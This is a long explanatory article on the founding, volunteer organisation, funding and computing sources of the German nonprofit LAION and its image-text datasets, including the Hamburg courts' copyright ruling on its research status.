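# Christoph Schuhmann and LAION: how a volunteer nonprofit was founded, organised and supplied with computing power

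## How volunteers on Discord built the first datasets in 2021

LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German nonprofit association that compiles and gives away data for training AI models. It grew out of conversations on the chat platform Discord in 2021. Its best-known release, LAION-5B, is a table of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with the text that described the image on its page. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on parts of that table. Christoph Schuhmann, then a schoolteacher of physics and computer science, led the work without pay.

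The group began with volunteers, no laboratory and hardly any money. Other people then lent it computers, and it later became a small registered association. Throughout, it published most of what it made.

Schuhmann was not a machine learning researcher. He described spending five or six years reading and taking online courses in his spare time in a June 2023 interview with devmio, an online platform for software developers, published as MLcon's *AI as a Superpower* (2023). His earlier work in education may have been better preparation. He had made a crowdfunded documentary about schools without grades or a fixed curriculum, and then tutorials on how to start such a school. He said this work taught him how to set up a grassroots nonprofit. The film is very probably *Schools of Trust*, which he directed. Its makers visited 20 schools in five countries over more than two years, according to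 a description published by Common House.

### The missing data

In January 2021 the AI company OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that drew pictures from written descriptions, and CLIP, a model that scored how well a text matched a picture. OpenAI had trained both on large collections of image-text pairs, which are images with words that describe them. It released no version of DALL-E. It released small and medium versions of CLIP but kept back the training code and the 400 million pairs used to train the model, as Schuhmann noted in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (2021).

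DALL-E's quality shocked Schuhmann. In a Bloomberg feature reprinted by Gulf News, he recalled thinking that the technology would do society real harm if it ended up "centralized to one, two or three companies".

Philip Wang, a programmer known for writing open versions of new AI papers within days, wrote an open version of DALL-E, and hobbyists on Discord trained it on small collections. The results showed that the design worked, but hardly anyone outside a few companies had enough data to go further. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues later compared the existing collections in *LAION-5B* (2022). The larger public ones with usable English captions held about 12 million image-text pairs. One called YFCC100M nominally held 100 million, but its texts often had little to do with its pictures, and OpenAI's researchers had kept only 15 million after cleaning it. Google's researchers, meanwhile,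 trained models on private collections of 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion pairs.

Nobody on Discord could pay people to caption hundreds of millions of photographs. Schuhmann's suggestion was that the web had already captioned them.

### From web page to table row

The volunteers got their raw material from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that regularly copies much of the public web and gives the copies away. A recent snapshot covers around 3 billion pages and takes up more than 300 terabytes. The volunteers could skip most of that, because Common Crawl also publishes smaller files that hold only metadata, including every link and every image tag (the code that places a picture on a page). Their script searched these files for image tags with alt text, a short description that a site's owner can attach to a picture. Browsers show alt text if the picture fails to load, and screen readers read it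 aloud to blind visitors. Each picture's address and its alt text made one candidate pair.

A program then downloaded the picture. It dropped the pair if the text had fewer than five characters or the image file was smaller than 5 kilobytes. It also checked the pair against shared records of what the project had already collected and which addresses had failed to respond. Pairs that passed these checks went to CLIP.

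CLIP turns an image into a long list of numbers, and it turns a text into another list of the same length. Its training pushes the two lists to point in similar directions when image and text belong together. Cosine similarity measures how close the directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point opposite ways. For example, suppose CLIP used lists of two numbers instead of hundreds, and gave an image (3, 4) and its alt text (12, −5). The products add up to 36 − 20 = 16, the lengths are 5 and 13, and the similarity is 16/65, or about 0.25.

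*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) gives a threshold of 0.3 for the group's first large dataset, so that pair would have been discarded. In a sample of LAION rows that a user posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, a picture captioned "Lacoste navy textured lace-up sneakers" scored 0.375, well above the threshold. Another, captioned as a Thai-style soup with beef, scored 0.290 and fell just below it, though nothing in the caption looks wrong.

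CLIP rarely gives scores much higher than these, although the maximum is 1. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp counted only 22,645 pairs above 0.5 in all of LAION-5B, and the highest-scoring pairs were mostly pictures of text with alt text that repeated the same words.

For each pair that passed, the program wrote a row with the image's address, alt text, size, score and, where it could find one, licence. LAION's *Questions, answered* stresses that the public dataset contains no pictures. Anyone who wants to train a model has to download the images again from the original sites. The volunteers also made a 10-terabyte version of LAION-400M that included the pictures, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, but Schuhmann's release post marked it for internal use because of licensing issues. The programs also used CLIP to tag sexual images and to remove pairs that looked illegal, but this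 filter later proved to have missed some.

The group checked how well the captions fit the images in 3,456 samples and found three bad ones, less than 0.1 percent. The check was small and done by the people who had built the filter, but only a very large error would make the result bad. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues also trained Wang's copy of DALL-E on about 7 million random pairs, using a single gaming graphics card, and got recognisable pictures.

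Schuhmann wrote that a threshold of 0.28 or 0.29 had also seemed fine in many cases, but that the group settled on 0.3 to be careful. For LAION-5B, the group lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for all others, which it scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. The filter still removed about 90 percent of the roughly 50 billion candidate pairs. That left 5.85 billion: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion with texts too short or odd for the software to assign a language.

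Buschek and Thorp found that 16 percent of the pairs in LAION-5B sit within 0.01 of the cut-off, so raising the threshold by that amount would have removed 937 million of them. They also believe that LAION picked its thresholds by training a model and testing it against standard benchmarks. Beaumont (2022) gave a simpler account in the release announcement, *LAION-5B*, saying that people looked at test results and decided. Beaumont helped build the dataset and is therefore the better source on this point.

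Buschek and Thorp's larger criticism is that the method limits what the dataset can contain. Website owners often write alt text for search engines, with sales in mind, and about one pair in forty comes from Pinterest alone. The volunteers then used CLIP to filter out pairs whose text did not fit the image. Anything CLIP was bad at recognising was likely to be left out, and nobody can say exactly what that was, because OpenAI has never disclosed CLIP's training data. The volunteers had little choice, since only an automatic filter was practical and CLIP was the one OpenAI had released.

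### Fifty notebooks and a tracker

Schuhmann tested his first script on a single gigabyte of Common Crawl data. Two programmers with more experience started an efficient version but never finished it, because they were busy with GPT-J, an open language model. So in the spring of 2021 Schuhmann wrote what he called "a huge spaghetti code" in Google Colab, a service that lets people run programs on Google's computers for free, and asked for help on Discord. A volunteer, who Schuhmann later learned was 15, offered to write the missing part, a server to coordinate many copies of the program.

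The group called that server the tracker. It kept a list of Common Crawl files and recorded which were done, which were open and who was working on what. The volunteers named the project Crawling@Home, and its client code shows how each volunteer's machine, or worker, handled a job. The worker checked the tracker for remaining jobs, took one, downloaded its piece of Common Crawl (about a gigabyte in the early version), worked through the images, reported how many pairs it had found and then requested the next job. Volunteers could choose a nickname for a leaderboard. Nobody had to assign tasks or trust a stranger with more than one small piece of the work, and volunteers could stop if they lost interest.

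The first workers were Colab notebooks. Schuhmann recruited a few people, opened some extra accounts, and soon had about 50 notebooks running around the clock. They uploaded their results to Google Drive, which was the quickest option to set up. Schuhmann called it "a complete disaster", since Drive was not designed for that kind of traffic. Later versions sent results to the project's own intermediate servers, which held them until they could be moved to permanent storage.

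Within a few weeks, the notebooks had filtered 3 million image-text pairs, about as many as Google's well-known Conceptual Captions dataset contained. This was less than one percent of what OpenAI had used for CLIP, but it convinced people on Discord that the project was real, and they began to offer hardware. One had 50 idle small virtual machines from work, and another had a spare high-end graphics card.

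The offers spread beyond the AI community. On 9 August 2021, Data Horde's newsletter for digital archivists, *This Week in Archiving 08/09/2021* (2021), invited readers with spare processing power to join and printed a command that would start a worker on any computer with the right software. A Reddit forum for people who hoard data had a tutorial. In the release post, Schuhmann also thanked "friends and relatives that did not know what they were helping with".

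Spreading the work this widely also made technical sense, because downloading was the bottleneck. One or two processor cores could saturate a home internet connection, so adding another household helped more than using a faster computer in the same one. Scoring with CLIP needed a graphics card, which sat idle while images downloaded. The volunteers first had each worker do everything, then split the job in two. Ordinary computers downloaded images and saved them to an intermediate server, and machines with graphics cards fetched them from there for scoring. With 100 single-core downloaders and one good card, the new arrangement added as many as 25 million pairs a day. At that pace, LAION-400M would have taken less than three weeks.

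Dozens of workers were requesting images at once, often from the same sites, and both website operators and automatic defences sent the project abuse alerts. The workers downloaded images hundreds of millions of times from the servers that hosted them, although LAION has since pointed out that Crawling@Home, despite its name, never crawled the web pages themselves, because Common Crawl had already done so. The volunteers traced much of the trouble to the order of the jobs. Neighbouring files in Common Crawl tended to point to the same images, and the tracker had been assigning the files in sequence. Shuffling them sharply reduced the overlap, and the shared record of known addresses stopped most of the repeat visits.

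After three months the volunteers had 413 million pairs, more than 30 times as many as the largest version of Conceptual Captions. Schuhmann remembered the group as about 100 people who knew each other only by their aliases. The LAION-400M paper lists nine authors under their real names. Five gave only LAION as their affiliation. The other four also worked at a technology firm or at research institutions, including the Technical University of Munich and the supercomputing centre at Jülich.

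Spare machines were not enough to build LAION-5B, and most of the work now ran on computing power that somebody was paying for. The group downloaded the data with about 300 of the smallest cloud computers it could find, each of which processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links would take four to six months. The group kept the tracker's basic idea, using a database to hand out random batches of links.

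### Which came first, the dataset or the association

The Hamburg regional court dated the association's founding meeting to 7 July 2021 in its judgment on a photographer's copyright suit against the association (LG Hamburg, 2024), which the appeal court upheld in December 2025. Schuhmann published LAION-400M on 20 August 2021, more than six weeks after that date, but he told devmio that the group set up the association after the dataset's surprising success.

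The court's date is safer because it comes from the minutes of the meeting, while Schuhmann was speaking from memory two years later. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. If the three months of collecting ended with the release in August, the founding meeting took place about halfway through, before the dataset was finished but probably after the early success of the first 3 million pairs had brought in the offers of help.

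The rest of the sequence is fairly certain. CLIP and DALL-E appeared in January 2021. The group opened its own Discord server in March, according to the newsletter article *LAION Roars*, and Schuhmann wrote the Colab program that spring. The founding meeting followed in July and LAION-400M in August. According to the court, LAION-5B was made in the second half of 2021, after the founding. Schuhmann recalled that it was not quite 70 percent done at the end of that year, and Beaumont announced the release on 31 March 2022.

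Sources differ on who founded LAION. *LAION Roars* describes Schuhmann and two co-founders meeting on a Discord server for AI enthusiasts. *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023), published by Helmholtz, the German research organisation to which the Jülich centre belongs, names two of the centre's scientists, Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti, as co-founders. The LAION-400M paper does not list Cherti as an author. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall to Democratised AI*, a profile of Robert Kaczmarczyk, the author from Munich, lists him as a founding member too. Part of the confusion is surely that "founder" can mean someone who was in the chat that spring or someone who helped to set up the association in July, and these may not have been the same people.

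## Where the money and computing power came from

LAION needed very little money to compile lists of image links, but a lot of computing power to train models on the images. The cloud machines that Schuhmann and colleagues used to download the images for LAION-5B each had two processor cores, one gigabyte of memory and a 10-megabit connection, slower than many home connections. Scoring the images did not take many graphics processors (GPUs) either. The small version of CLIP can score about 1,800 images a second on an A100, the Nvidia chip that many AI laboratories used at the time. At that speed, scoring 50 billion candidates takes roughly 7,700 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour).

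Training takes far more computing power than filtering. A filter handles each pair once, whereas a training program often goes through the same pairs many times and adjusts the whole model after every batch. Larger models also need more arithmetic per pair. Of the models that Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained for *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), the one that needed the most computing power does about 26 times as much arithmetic per pair as the small CLIP model that filtered LAION-5B. Training it took nearly 230,000 GPU hours, about 30 times the estimate for the whole filtering job.

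Volunteers had split up the downloads, but they could not have split this training among gaming cards in their homes, because their internet connections would have been too slow. CLIP learns by comparing every image in a batch with every text in it. The batches held tens of thousands of pairs, spread over hundreds of processors, and each processor needed results from all the others before the next step. On the Jülich supercomputer that did most of this training, each group of four GPUs had network links with a combined speed of 800 gigabits per second, 80,000 times as fast as the connection of one machine used to download LAION-5B.

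### The first donors

Less than an hour after Schuhmann announced LAION-400M in August 2021, Hugging Face emailed him to offer support. He also wrote on Discord that with $5,000 the group could probably collect a billion pairs. Someone answered, "If it's so little, I'll pay it." Schuhmann later told devmio that this donor, whom he did not name, had his own image-generation startup and went on to become chief engineer of Midjourney, which sells a well-known image generator.

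At $5,000 per billion pairs, LAION-5B would have cost about $29,000. Schuhmann later put the budget at "maybe" $10,000 from donors, according to Gulf News. Both sums are small for a dataset that large companies later used.

It is unclear how much Hugging Face gave. Gulf News reported a one-off donation in 2021, but the LAION-5B paper thanks Hugging Face and Stability AI for "continuous financial support". In 2023 Schuhmann still described Hugging Face as the main source of the money in the association's bank account. Hugging Face may have paid more than once, or the paper's wording may have been a courtesy. Hugging Face also hosted LAION's datasets and models for free. An online archive called The Eye hosted backups and the lists of numbers that CLIP had produced for the images, which came to 9 terabytes. LAION also asked the public for money in an undated GoFundMe appeal called *Democratize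 Artificial Intelligence*.

### Stability AI's idle processors

Around the end of 2021, Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, appeared on Discord, said he was a former hedge fund manager, and offered to pay for computing power without conditions. The group thought he was a crank. About four weeks later, it got access to cloud GPUs that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022.

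Stability AI's cluster, which ran in Amazon's cloud, became much larger than that first gift. In June 2023 Schuhmann said it had 4,000 GPUs, "or now 5600". Members approved by LAION's core team could run jobs on idle GPUs, but Stability AI could take them back at any time, so jobs had to save their progress often or risk losing days of work. The arrangement cost the company little, since the GPUs would otherwise have sat unused, and it gave volunteers access to hardware they could not have rented themselves.

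Outside computing power made an early difference to LAIONIDE, a volunteer project that retrained GLIDE, an OpenAI image generator whose public version could not draw people. The project began on a gaming card with so little memory that it could process only one image at a time. Stability AI then supplied a machine with eight A100s, and the second version trained on about 25 million pairs.

Stability AI also hired two of LAION's researchers, according to Gulf News. Cherti and colleagues list Richard Vencu, LAION's engineering lead, under both organisations, and thank him for his work on a computing system that researchers and citizen scientists could use.

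### Public supercomputers

LAION's other big source of computing power was publicly funded supercomputers. Germany and the European Union pay for these machines and give researchers free time on them. A researcher, normally at a university or public institute, submits a proposal explaining the scientific question, how many hours the work needs and why it requires such a large machine. Experts review the proposals, and successful applicants get a set number of hours to use within a fixed period. Applicants also have to show that their software runs well on many processors at once. LAION's training code scaled well, running at about 84 percent of the ideal speed on 1,024 GPUs.

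A Discord community would have had trouble making such an application. Jenia Jitsev, one of LAION's founders, was well placed to make one because he led a laboratory for large-scale machine learning at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Schuhmann told devmio that LAION was lucky to have access to Jülich's JUWELS machine, which he attributed to Jitsev's position there. The 2022 study's list of contributions credits Schuhmann and Jitsev with obtaining computing time and storage. Jitsev also led the project and ran experiments.

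Jitsev and his colleague Cherti received part of their funding from Germany's research ministry. Volunteers collected the data, but the scientists who used it to train and test models did so partly for their jobs. Accounts of LAION as a hobbyists' project tend to leave out this paid work.

The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, the association of Germany's three national computing centres, granted the time on JUWELS Booster, the part of the machine that holds 3,744 A100s. LAION's researchers first used it to copy OpenAI's CLIP. They adapted OpenCLIP, an open version of the CLIP training code, and trained models of four sizes on LAION-400M. The largest took 400 GPUs for 88 hours (35,200 GPU hours). This model correctly named the main object in 72.8 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without training on the test's examples. OpenAI's model of the same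 size scored 75.6 percent, so the volunteers' data was nearly as good for this purpose as the private collection it was meant to replace.

The largest single grant that Schuhmann mentioned was 6 million GPU hours on Summit, an American supercomputer that he described as the country's second largest. Summit's chips were a generation older than Jülich's, so an hour there provided less computing power. LAION shared the hours with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and Schuhmann said only that they were "training all kinds of models". LAION's *Team* page lists Irina Rish, a professor at the Université de Montréal, as a member. Falling Walls' *LAION* (2023) also lists Frontier, another American supercomputer, among the machines the group had used.

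### What a million GPU hours bought

The 2022 study by Cherti and colleagues is the best-documented use of this computing time. It measured how much CLIP models improve with more data, larger networks and longer training. Companies had published such studies, but mostly using private data that nobody else could check.

The researchers trained a model for each of the 27 combinations of three network sizes, three datasets (80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion pairs from LAION's collections) and three training lengths (3, 13 and 34 billion pairs processed, counting repeats). They had enough computing power to train two larger networks only once each. The 29 runs took 1,058,318 GPU hours and 370 megawatt-hours of electricity. Most of the work ran on JUWELS Booster and part of it on Stability AI's cluster. At one dollar per GPU hour, a low price at the time, the runs would have cost about a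 hundred times the $10,000 budget Schuhmann gave for the data.

The results followed a power law:

E = β × C^α

Here E is the error rate, C is the total computing used in training, and β and α are numbers fitted to the results. Because α is negative, the error falls as computing grows, and it falls faster when α is more negative. The study compared LAION's models with OpenAI's on ImageNet and on two retrieval tests, in which a model must find the picture that matches a caption. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

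| Test | α, trained on LAION data | α, trained on OpenAI's data | Cut in error from ten times the computing, LAION | Same, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| MS-COCO retrieval | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Flickr30K retrieval | −0.19 | −0.10 | 35% | 21% |

Extra computing power helped OpenAI's models more at naming objects and LAION's more at finding pictures. The researchers suspected that the training data caused this difference, because the network designs were the same and the training methods nearly the same. It is plausible that filtering with CLIP made LAION's data better suited to matching tasks, but the study did not test this, and there were few OpenAI models to compare with. The researchers also had too little computing time to tune every setting or add more points to the curves.

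Another result better shows the value of the grants. After processing 13 billion pairs, the smallest network did slightly worse on ImageNet when trained on the 2.3 billion pairs than on the 400 million (62.5 against 63.2 percent). After processing 34 billion, it did clearly better (66.5 against 64.1 percent). The longer run on the larger dataset used about 42,000 GPU hours, compared with 5,000 for the shorter one. A group with only enough computing power for the shorter runs might have concluded that most of LAION-5B's English data was useless.

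The best model reached 78 percent on ImageNet, and the researchers released it along with the others. They predicted that a larger network would reach 80.5 percent. By June 2023, Schuhmann said, a doctoral student had passed 80 percent with a larger model trained on Stability AI's cluster.

### The charge of data laundering

In the autumn of 2022 the writer and programmer Andy Baio accused AI companies of "data laundering". In an essay quoted by Nieman Lab (2022), a journalism site at Harvard, he wrote that leaving data collection and training to non-commercial groups "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". He reasoned that copyright infringement is harder to prove if the collection and training were non-commercial. A company can then build a product on the result.

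The history of Stable Diffusion fits this description fairly well. A nonprofit collected the data, and Robin Rombach, who Schuhmann recalled was still a student, trained the first prototype with his team. Mostaque had told Schuhmann in May 2022 that he wanted to support Rombach with computing time. The model then moved to Stability AI, which gave it its name, and by April 2023 the company was seeking a valuation of $4 billion.

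Schuhmann replied that LAION is "not a satellite organisation of Stability AI". He said the company came along after LAION-5B was almost finished and supported the group unconditionally. I wouldn't call the dataset almost finished at that point, because he said in the same interview that just under 70 percent of it was done when Mostaque approached the group at the end of 2021. The remaining 30 percent was about 1.75 billion pairs, more than four times the size of LAION-400M.

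The dates support his account better than the percentage does. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote in their paper that the filtering ran from September 2021 to January 2022. If Mostaque made his offer around New Year and the first GPUs arrived four weeks later, the filtering was ending by then. The paper still names Stability AI as one of the dataset's two sponsors, so the company must have helped, perhaps with later steps such as running a larger version of CLIP over all the images, which took a week on 32 A100s. Stability AI did not start the project, and there is no sign that it chose what went into the dataset.

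But Baio's argument does not depend on who started it, because a company can benefit from a nonprofit's data whenever it gets involved. The reply is also weaker for LAION-Aesthetics, the subset of LAION-5B that Schuhmann made by training a small model to predict how attractive each image would seem to people. Schuhmann says that Stability AI supported that work too and that he sent the result to Rombach. Researchers at Stability AI used LAION-Aesthetics to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of the scoring model.

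Google trained its Imagen model partly on LAION data, though it does not appear among LAION's sponsors. This supports Baio's point that companies gain from data that nonprofits collect, but it also suggests that Stability AI did not need to buy influence to get the data, since anyone could download it. The arrangement did not protect Stability AI from lawsuits. By April 2023 a group of artists and the picture agency Getty Images had both sued the company, and neither had sued LAION. Baio was right that companies gained, but there is little evidence that anyone set up LAION to shield them from liability. The Hamburg courts had to consider a separate question, whether a company had too much influence over LAION in the legal sense.

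### Who supplies the computing now

By 2025 much of the computing ran on public machines. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2025) acknowledge computing time on JUWELS Booster, two other Jülich systems and LEONARDO, an Italian supercomputer part-funded by the EU. Their follow-up to the 2022 study produced a model that scored 80.3 percent on ImageNet after processing 12.8 billion pairs, well under half as many as the earlier model that scored 78 percent. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which trained language models for comparing datasets, and *OpenThoughts* (2025), on data for teaching models to reason, drew on the same group of machines.

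*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a paper on training models to carry out tasks, also acknowledges MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona and JUPITER, Jülich's newest supercomputer. Part of the JUPITER time came from a competition for AI projects. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, lists an award to a LAION project on artificially generated training data. One part of the project, training models to test the data, has about 1.7 million GPU hours on H100s, the faster successor to the A100. That is more than the entire 2022 study used. The research team includes several companies, among them Black Forest Labs, the image-generation firm that Rombach co-founded after leaving Stability AI, but public money pays for the project's computing.

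Stability AI's support seems to have faded without an announcement. Schuhmann still described it as current in June 2023. Mostaque left the company in March 2024, and the machines named in these later papers are public. It is unclear when LAION's members last used the cluster, or whether anyone formally ended the arrangement.

Hugging Face still gives LAION storage. According to LAION's *News & releases*, Intel worked with it on EmoNet, a set of tools for recognising emotions, but that does not mean Intel supplied processors. Grass, which sells web data and so has a commercial interest in the field, gave LAION access to its data for LAION-BVD, a video dataset released in 2026. Grass's Hugging Face page directs customers to a Wynd Labs address and lists Andrej Radonjic, one of the dataset's authors, as a team member. There is no evidence that Grass or Wynd Labs gave computing time.

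LAION depends less on one company than it did in 2022, but it still depends heavily on Jitsev's laboratory. Three of the seven people credited with *LAION-Audio-XL*, a collection of sound recordings with descriptions, released in November 2026, belong to the laboratory: Jitsev, Gijs Wijngaard and Marianna Nezhurina.

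## The registered association and the court test of its nonprofit status

LAION e.V. holds a bank account, signs grant agreements and defends lawsuits for the wider group, because a Discord server cannot. The abbreviation "e.V." stands for *eingetragener Verein*, or registered association, the usual legal form of German sports clubs and choirs. Some large research bodies use it too. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Imprint* shows that the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, which runs applied research institutes across Germany, is a registered association.

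To set up a registered association, the founders hold a meeting, agree on statutes (the association's written rules) and elect a board. The board then applies to the register of associations, which a local court keeps. German law normally requires at least seven members for registration. LSB Sachsen-Anhalt's *Das Vereinsregister*, a guide for sports clubs, explains that the register records which board members may act for the association and every later change to the board. Registration makes the association a legal person separate from its members. Scheuch and Fischer (2024) note that a non-commercial association generally has a right to be registered, so registration is not a mark of quality.

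A registered association has no shares, so nobody can own or buy it. Its members control it by voting at meetings. According to *Einheit 17*, a law lecture by Fest (2026), a vote is generally void if the invitation to the meeting did not properly announce the subject of the vote.

The tax office decides separately whether an association has charitable status. To qualify, the association's statutes must commit it to a purpose that the tax code recognises, such as promoting science and research. LAION's stated purpose is to promote research and education, according to a Federal Court of Justice press release reprinted by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

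### Who belongs and who does the work

Anyone could join the Discord server and lend a computer, but most of the roughly 100 people who did so in 2021 never became members of the association, which is much smaller. In November 2026, LAION's team page listed 21 people. Five were listed as founders: Schuhmann, Jitsev, Vencu, Beaumont and Kaczmarczyk. Another three, Cherti and the programmers Theo Coombes and Aarush Katta, were listed as "founding members", bringing the total to eight, one more than the legal minimum. Ten others were listed as members, including professors at Stanford and in Tokyo, and three as research contributors. It is unclear whether everyone listed as a member has a vote.

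Schuhmann is the organisational lead, Jitsev the scientific lead and Vencu the engineering lead, while Kaczmarczyk looks after the community, operations and medical work. In March 2026 Schuhmann, Jitsev and Kaczmarczyk adopted LAION's *Gender Equality Plan Declaration* (2026). It makes the "chairpersons" responsible for the plan until somebody else takes over, so these three are probably the board. The EU's main research programme requires such a plan from research organisations applying for its grants, which may be why a small volunteer association has one. LAION is funded by donations and public research grants, according to its *About* page.

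The leadership has changed little since 2021. Eight of the nine people who wrote the LAION-400M paper are still on the team page. The page shows who belongs to LAION, but the author lists of its releases are a better guide to who does the work. Five of the nine LAION-400M authors gave LAION as their only affiliation. *LAION Big Video Dataset* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) credits 12 people, of whom only Schuhmann and Beaumont listed only LAION. Of the other ten, nine work at universities or research institutes, mainly in Tübingen and Jülich, and one works at the company Wynd Labs. Seven of the 12 did not list LAION at all.

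This is only one dataset, and researchers in Tübingen shared the lead on it, but it fits the pattern of the grants, which go mostly through Jitsev's laboratory at Jülich. LAION now looks more like a shared name for academic projects than a club of hobbyists. That would make it easier to call LAION a research organisation today, but the lawsuit that tested whether it was one concerned a photograph it copied in 2021.

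### The photographer's claim

Robert Kneschke is a stock photographer based in Berlin, according to heise's *AI Training*. He had licensed a photograph through the picture agency Bigstock, whose website showed a watermarked preview. LAION's software downloaded the preview while building LAION-5B. Kneschke asked the Hamburg regional court to forbid LAION from copying the picture for training datasets, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

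LAION admitted the copying, so it needed an exception in copyright law. Germany had brought two relevant exceptions into force in June 2021, a month before LAION's founding meeting, to implement an EU directive.

The general mining exception is section 44b of the German Copyright Act. It lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically for information, for example about patterns or correlations. Rights holders can opt out, but for works on the internet the opt-out counts only if it is machine-readable.

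The research exception, section 60d, covers universities, research institutes and other institutions that do scientific research, if they pursue non-commercial purposes or meet one of two other conditions. Rights holders cannot opt out of it. A research organisation loses the exception if it works with a private company that has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results.

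Bigstock's terms of use banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" from its website. The ban made no difference if LAION was a non-commercial research organisation. Otherwise, the case depended on whether the ban was machine-readable.

LAION also relied on a third exception, for temporary copies, and said its software had deleted each image straight after the analysis. The court rejected this in the first judgment, LG Hamburg's *Urteil vom 27.09.2024* (2024), because LAION had not said how long it kept the files and had deliberately programmed both the download and the deletion. The court did not resolve the two sides' dispute about whether LAION had deleted the photograph at all. Kneschke had some reason to question the deletion, since the volunteers had made an internal version of LAION-400M that contained pictures.

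### Was LAION a research organisation?

Kneschke denied that LAION was registered when it copied his photograph, that the statutes it showed the court were the valid ones, and that its board and members worked unpaid. The court made no separate finding on any of these points. It probably did not need to, because section 60d does not require registration, particular statutes or unpaid staff.

He also argued that LAION's statutes committed it only to the "promotion of research", not to doing research. This argument would exclude much of German science. DWI's *Vereinssatzung* (2026), the statutes of a materials research institute in Aachen, gives the institute's purpose as the promotion of science and research, because that is the tax code's wording. Fraunhofer's full name also describes it as a society for the promotion of applied research.

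A more serious objection was that collecting links is not research. LAION replied that it had published its method so that others could follow and build on it, that scientific works had cited its LAION-5B paper 1,403 times by April 2024, and that it also trained models. The court defined research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge, and held that this includes preparatory steps, such as collecting data from which someone will later draw conclusions. The court found it enough that LAION had published the dataset free of charge, making it available to researchers, so it did not decide whether LAION also did research by training models.

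This is a generous reading, since it lets LAION qualify largely because of what other people might learn from its data. But much of science depends on people who compile catalogues and measurements for others to use, and it would be strange to deny that they are doing research.

### The company ties

Kneschke also argued that companies had too much influence over LAION. He said that one company had paid for the dataset and placed its employees in important positions. The published judgment leaves out the company's name, but the details fit Stability AI, where one of LAION's co-founders was head of machine learning operations and another LAION member was a research scientist.

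LAION answered that the company had supplied computing power in the founding phase but no money, and that the two had not cooperated further. It added that the company got no preferential access to results, and that neither the company nor any of its legal representatives belonged to the association.

If the company was Stability AI, part of this answer is hard to believe, because the LAION-5B paper thanks Stability AI for financial support and LAION's members were still using Stability AI's cluster in June 2023. LG Hamburg did not examine the discrepancy. Kneschke had the burden of proof, and the court held that two employees did not amount to decisive influence. He had also not claimed that the company got preferential access.

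Kneschke did make that claim about somebody else. He said that one of LAION's co-founders, in a chat message of 28 September 2021, had urged the others to hurry because a backer had given $5,000. The backer was to get the data even if LAION could not yet release it to the public. Kneschke said the backer worked for a commercial AI company. The sum matches the gift from the future Midjourney engineer whom Schuhmann described to devmio, so it was probably the same donor.

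LAION did not dispute that the chat had taken place. It was the most damaging evidence in the case, because early access for a paying backer is at least close to what the law forbids. The court did not decide whether the message meant what Kneschke said or whether a promise of early access would be enough. Kneschke had not said that the backer received the data early, and there was no evidence that the backer's company had a decisive influence over LAION. His argument failed because the prohibition applies only when a company has both decisive influence and preferential access.

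LAION's legal form helped its case. The preamble to the EU directive describes decisive influence as control that a company has through its structural position, for instance as a shareholder or member. LAION has no shareholders, and according to its submission the company was not a member. A company could still gain a lot of influence over an association without a vote by supplying most of its computers, and a test based on formal control would tend to miss this.

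### Why commercial use did not matter

The regional court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION's purpose was non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away and was not using it to develop a paid product. The test is whether the research activity itself is non-commercial, regardless of how the institution is organised, who finances it, or whether companies might train commercial models on the data. Some members had paid jobs, but that did not make their employers' business LAION's business.

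The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht), Hamburg's appeal court, upheld the result on 10 December 2025. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), it regarded creating the dataset as applied research, meaning a methodical process that others could check and that aimed at gaining knowledge later. According to the Federal Court's summary of the appeal judgment, published by CEPIC, an open-source approach naturally makes results available to everyone, including companies.

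A nonprofit keeps its exception as long as no company controls it, which will not satisfy critics who accuse AI companies of data laundering. But if commercial use by others removed the exception, a university could lose it whenever a company downloaded one of its public datasets. Researchers would then have to keep their data private or restrict who could use it.

The exception also does not extend to companies that train on LAION-5B. They make their own copies of the pictures and need their own legal basis for doing so, which they may not have. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in a case about a language model that the general mining exception covers copying to compile training data but not copying during the training itself, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database. The case went to appeal.

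### The opt-out and the scholars' objections

The two Hamburg courts took different views of Bigstock's ban. The regional court did not have to decide whether the ban was a valid opt-out, since the research exception already protected LAION, but it was inclined to think it was. It thought an opt-out in ordinary language could count as machine-readable if software could interpret it. The court reasoned that LAION probably had such software in 2021, because its filter had to interpret the content of image descriptions.

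This last step is not convincing, because matching a short text to a picture, as CLIP did, is much simpler than finding a website's terms of use, reading a list of forbidden activities and working out that one of them applied to a preview image on another page.

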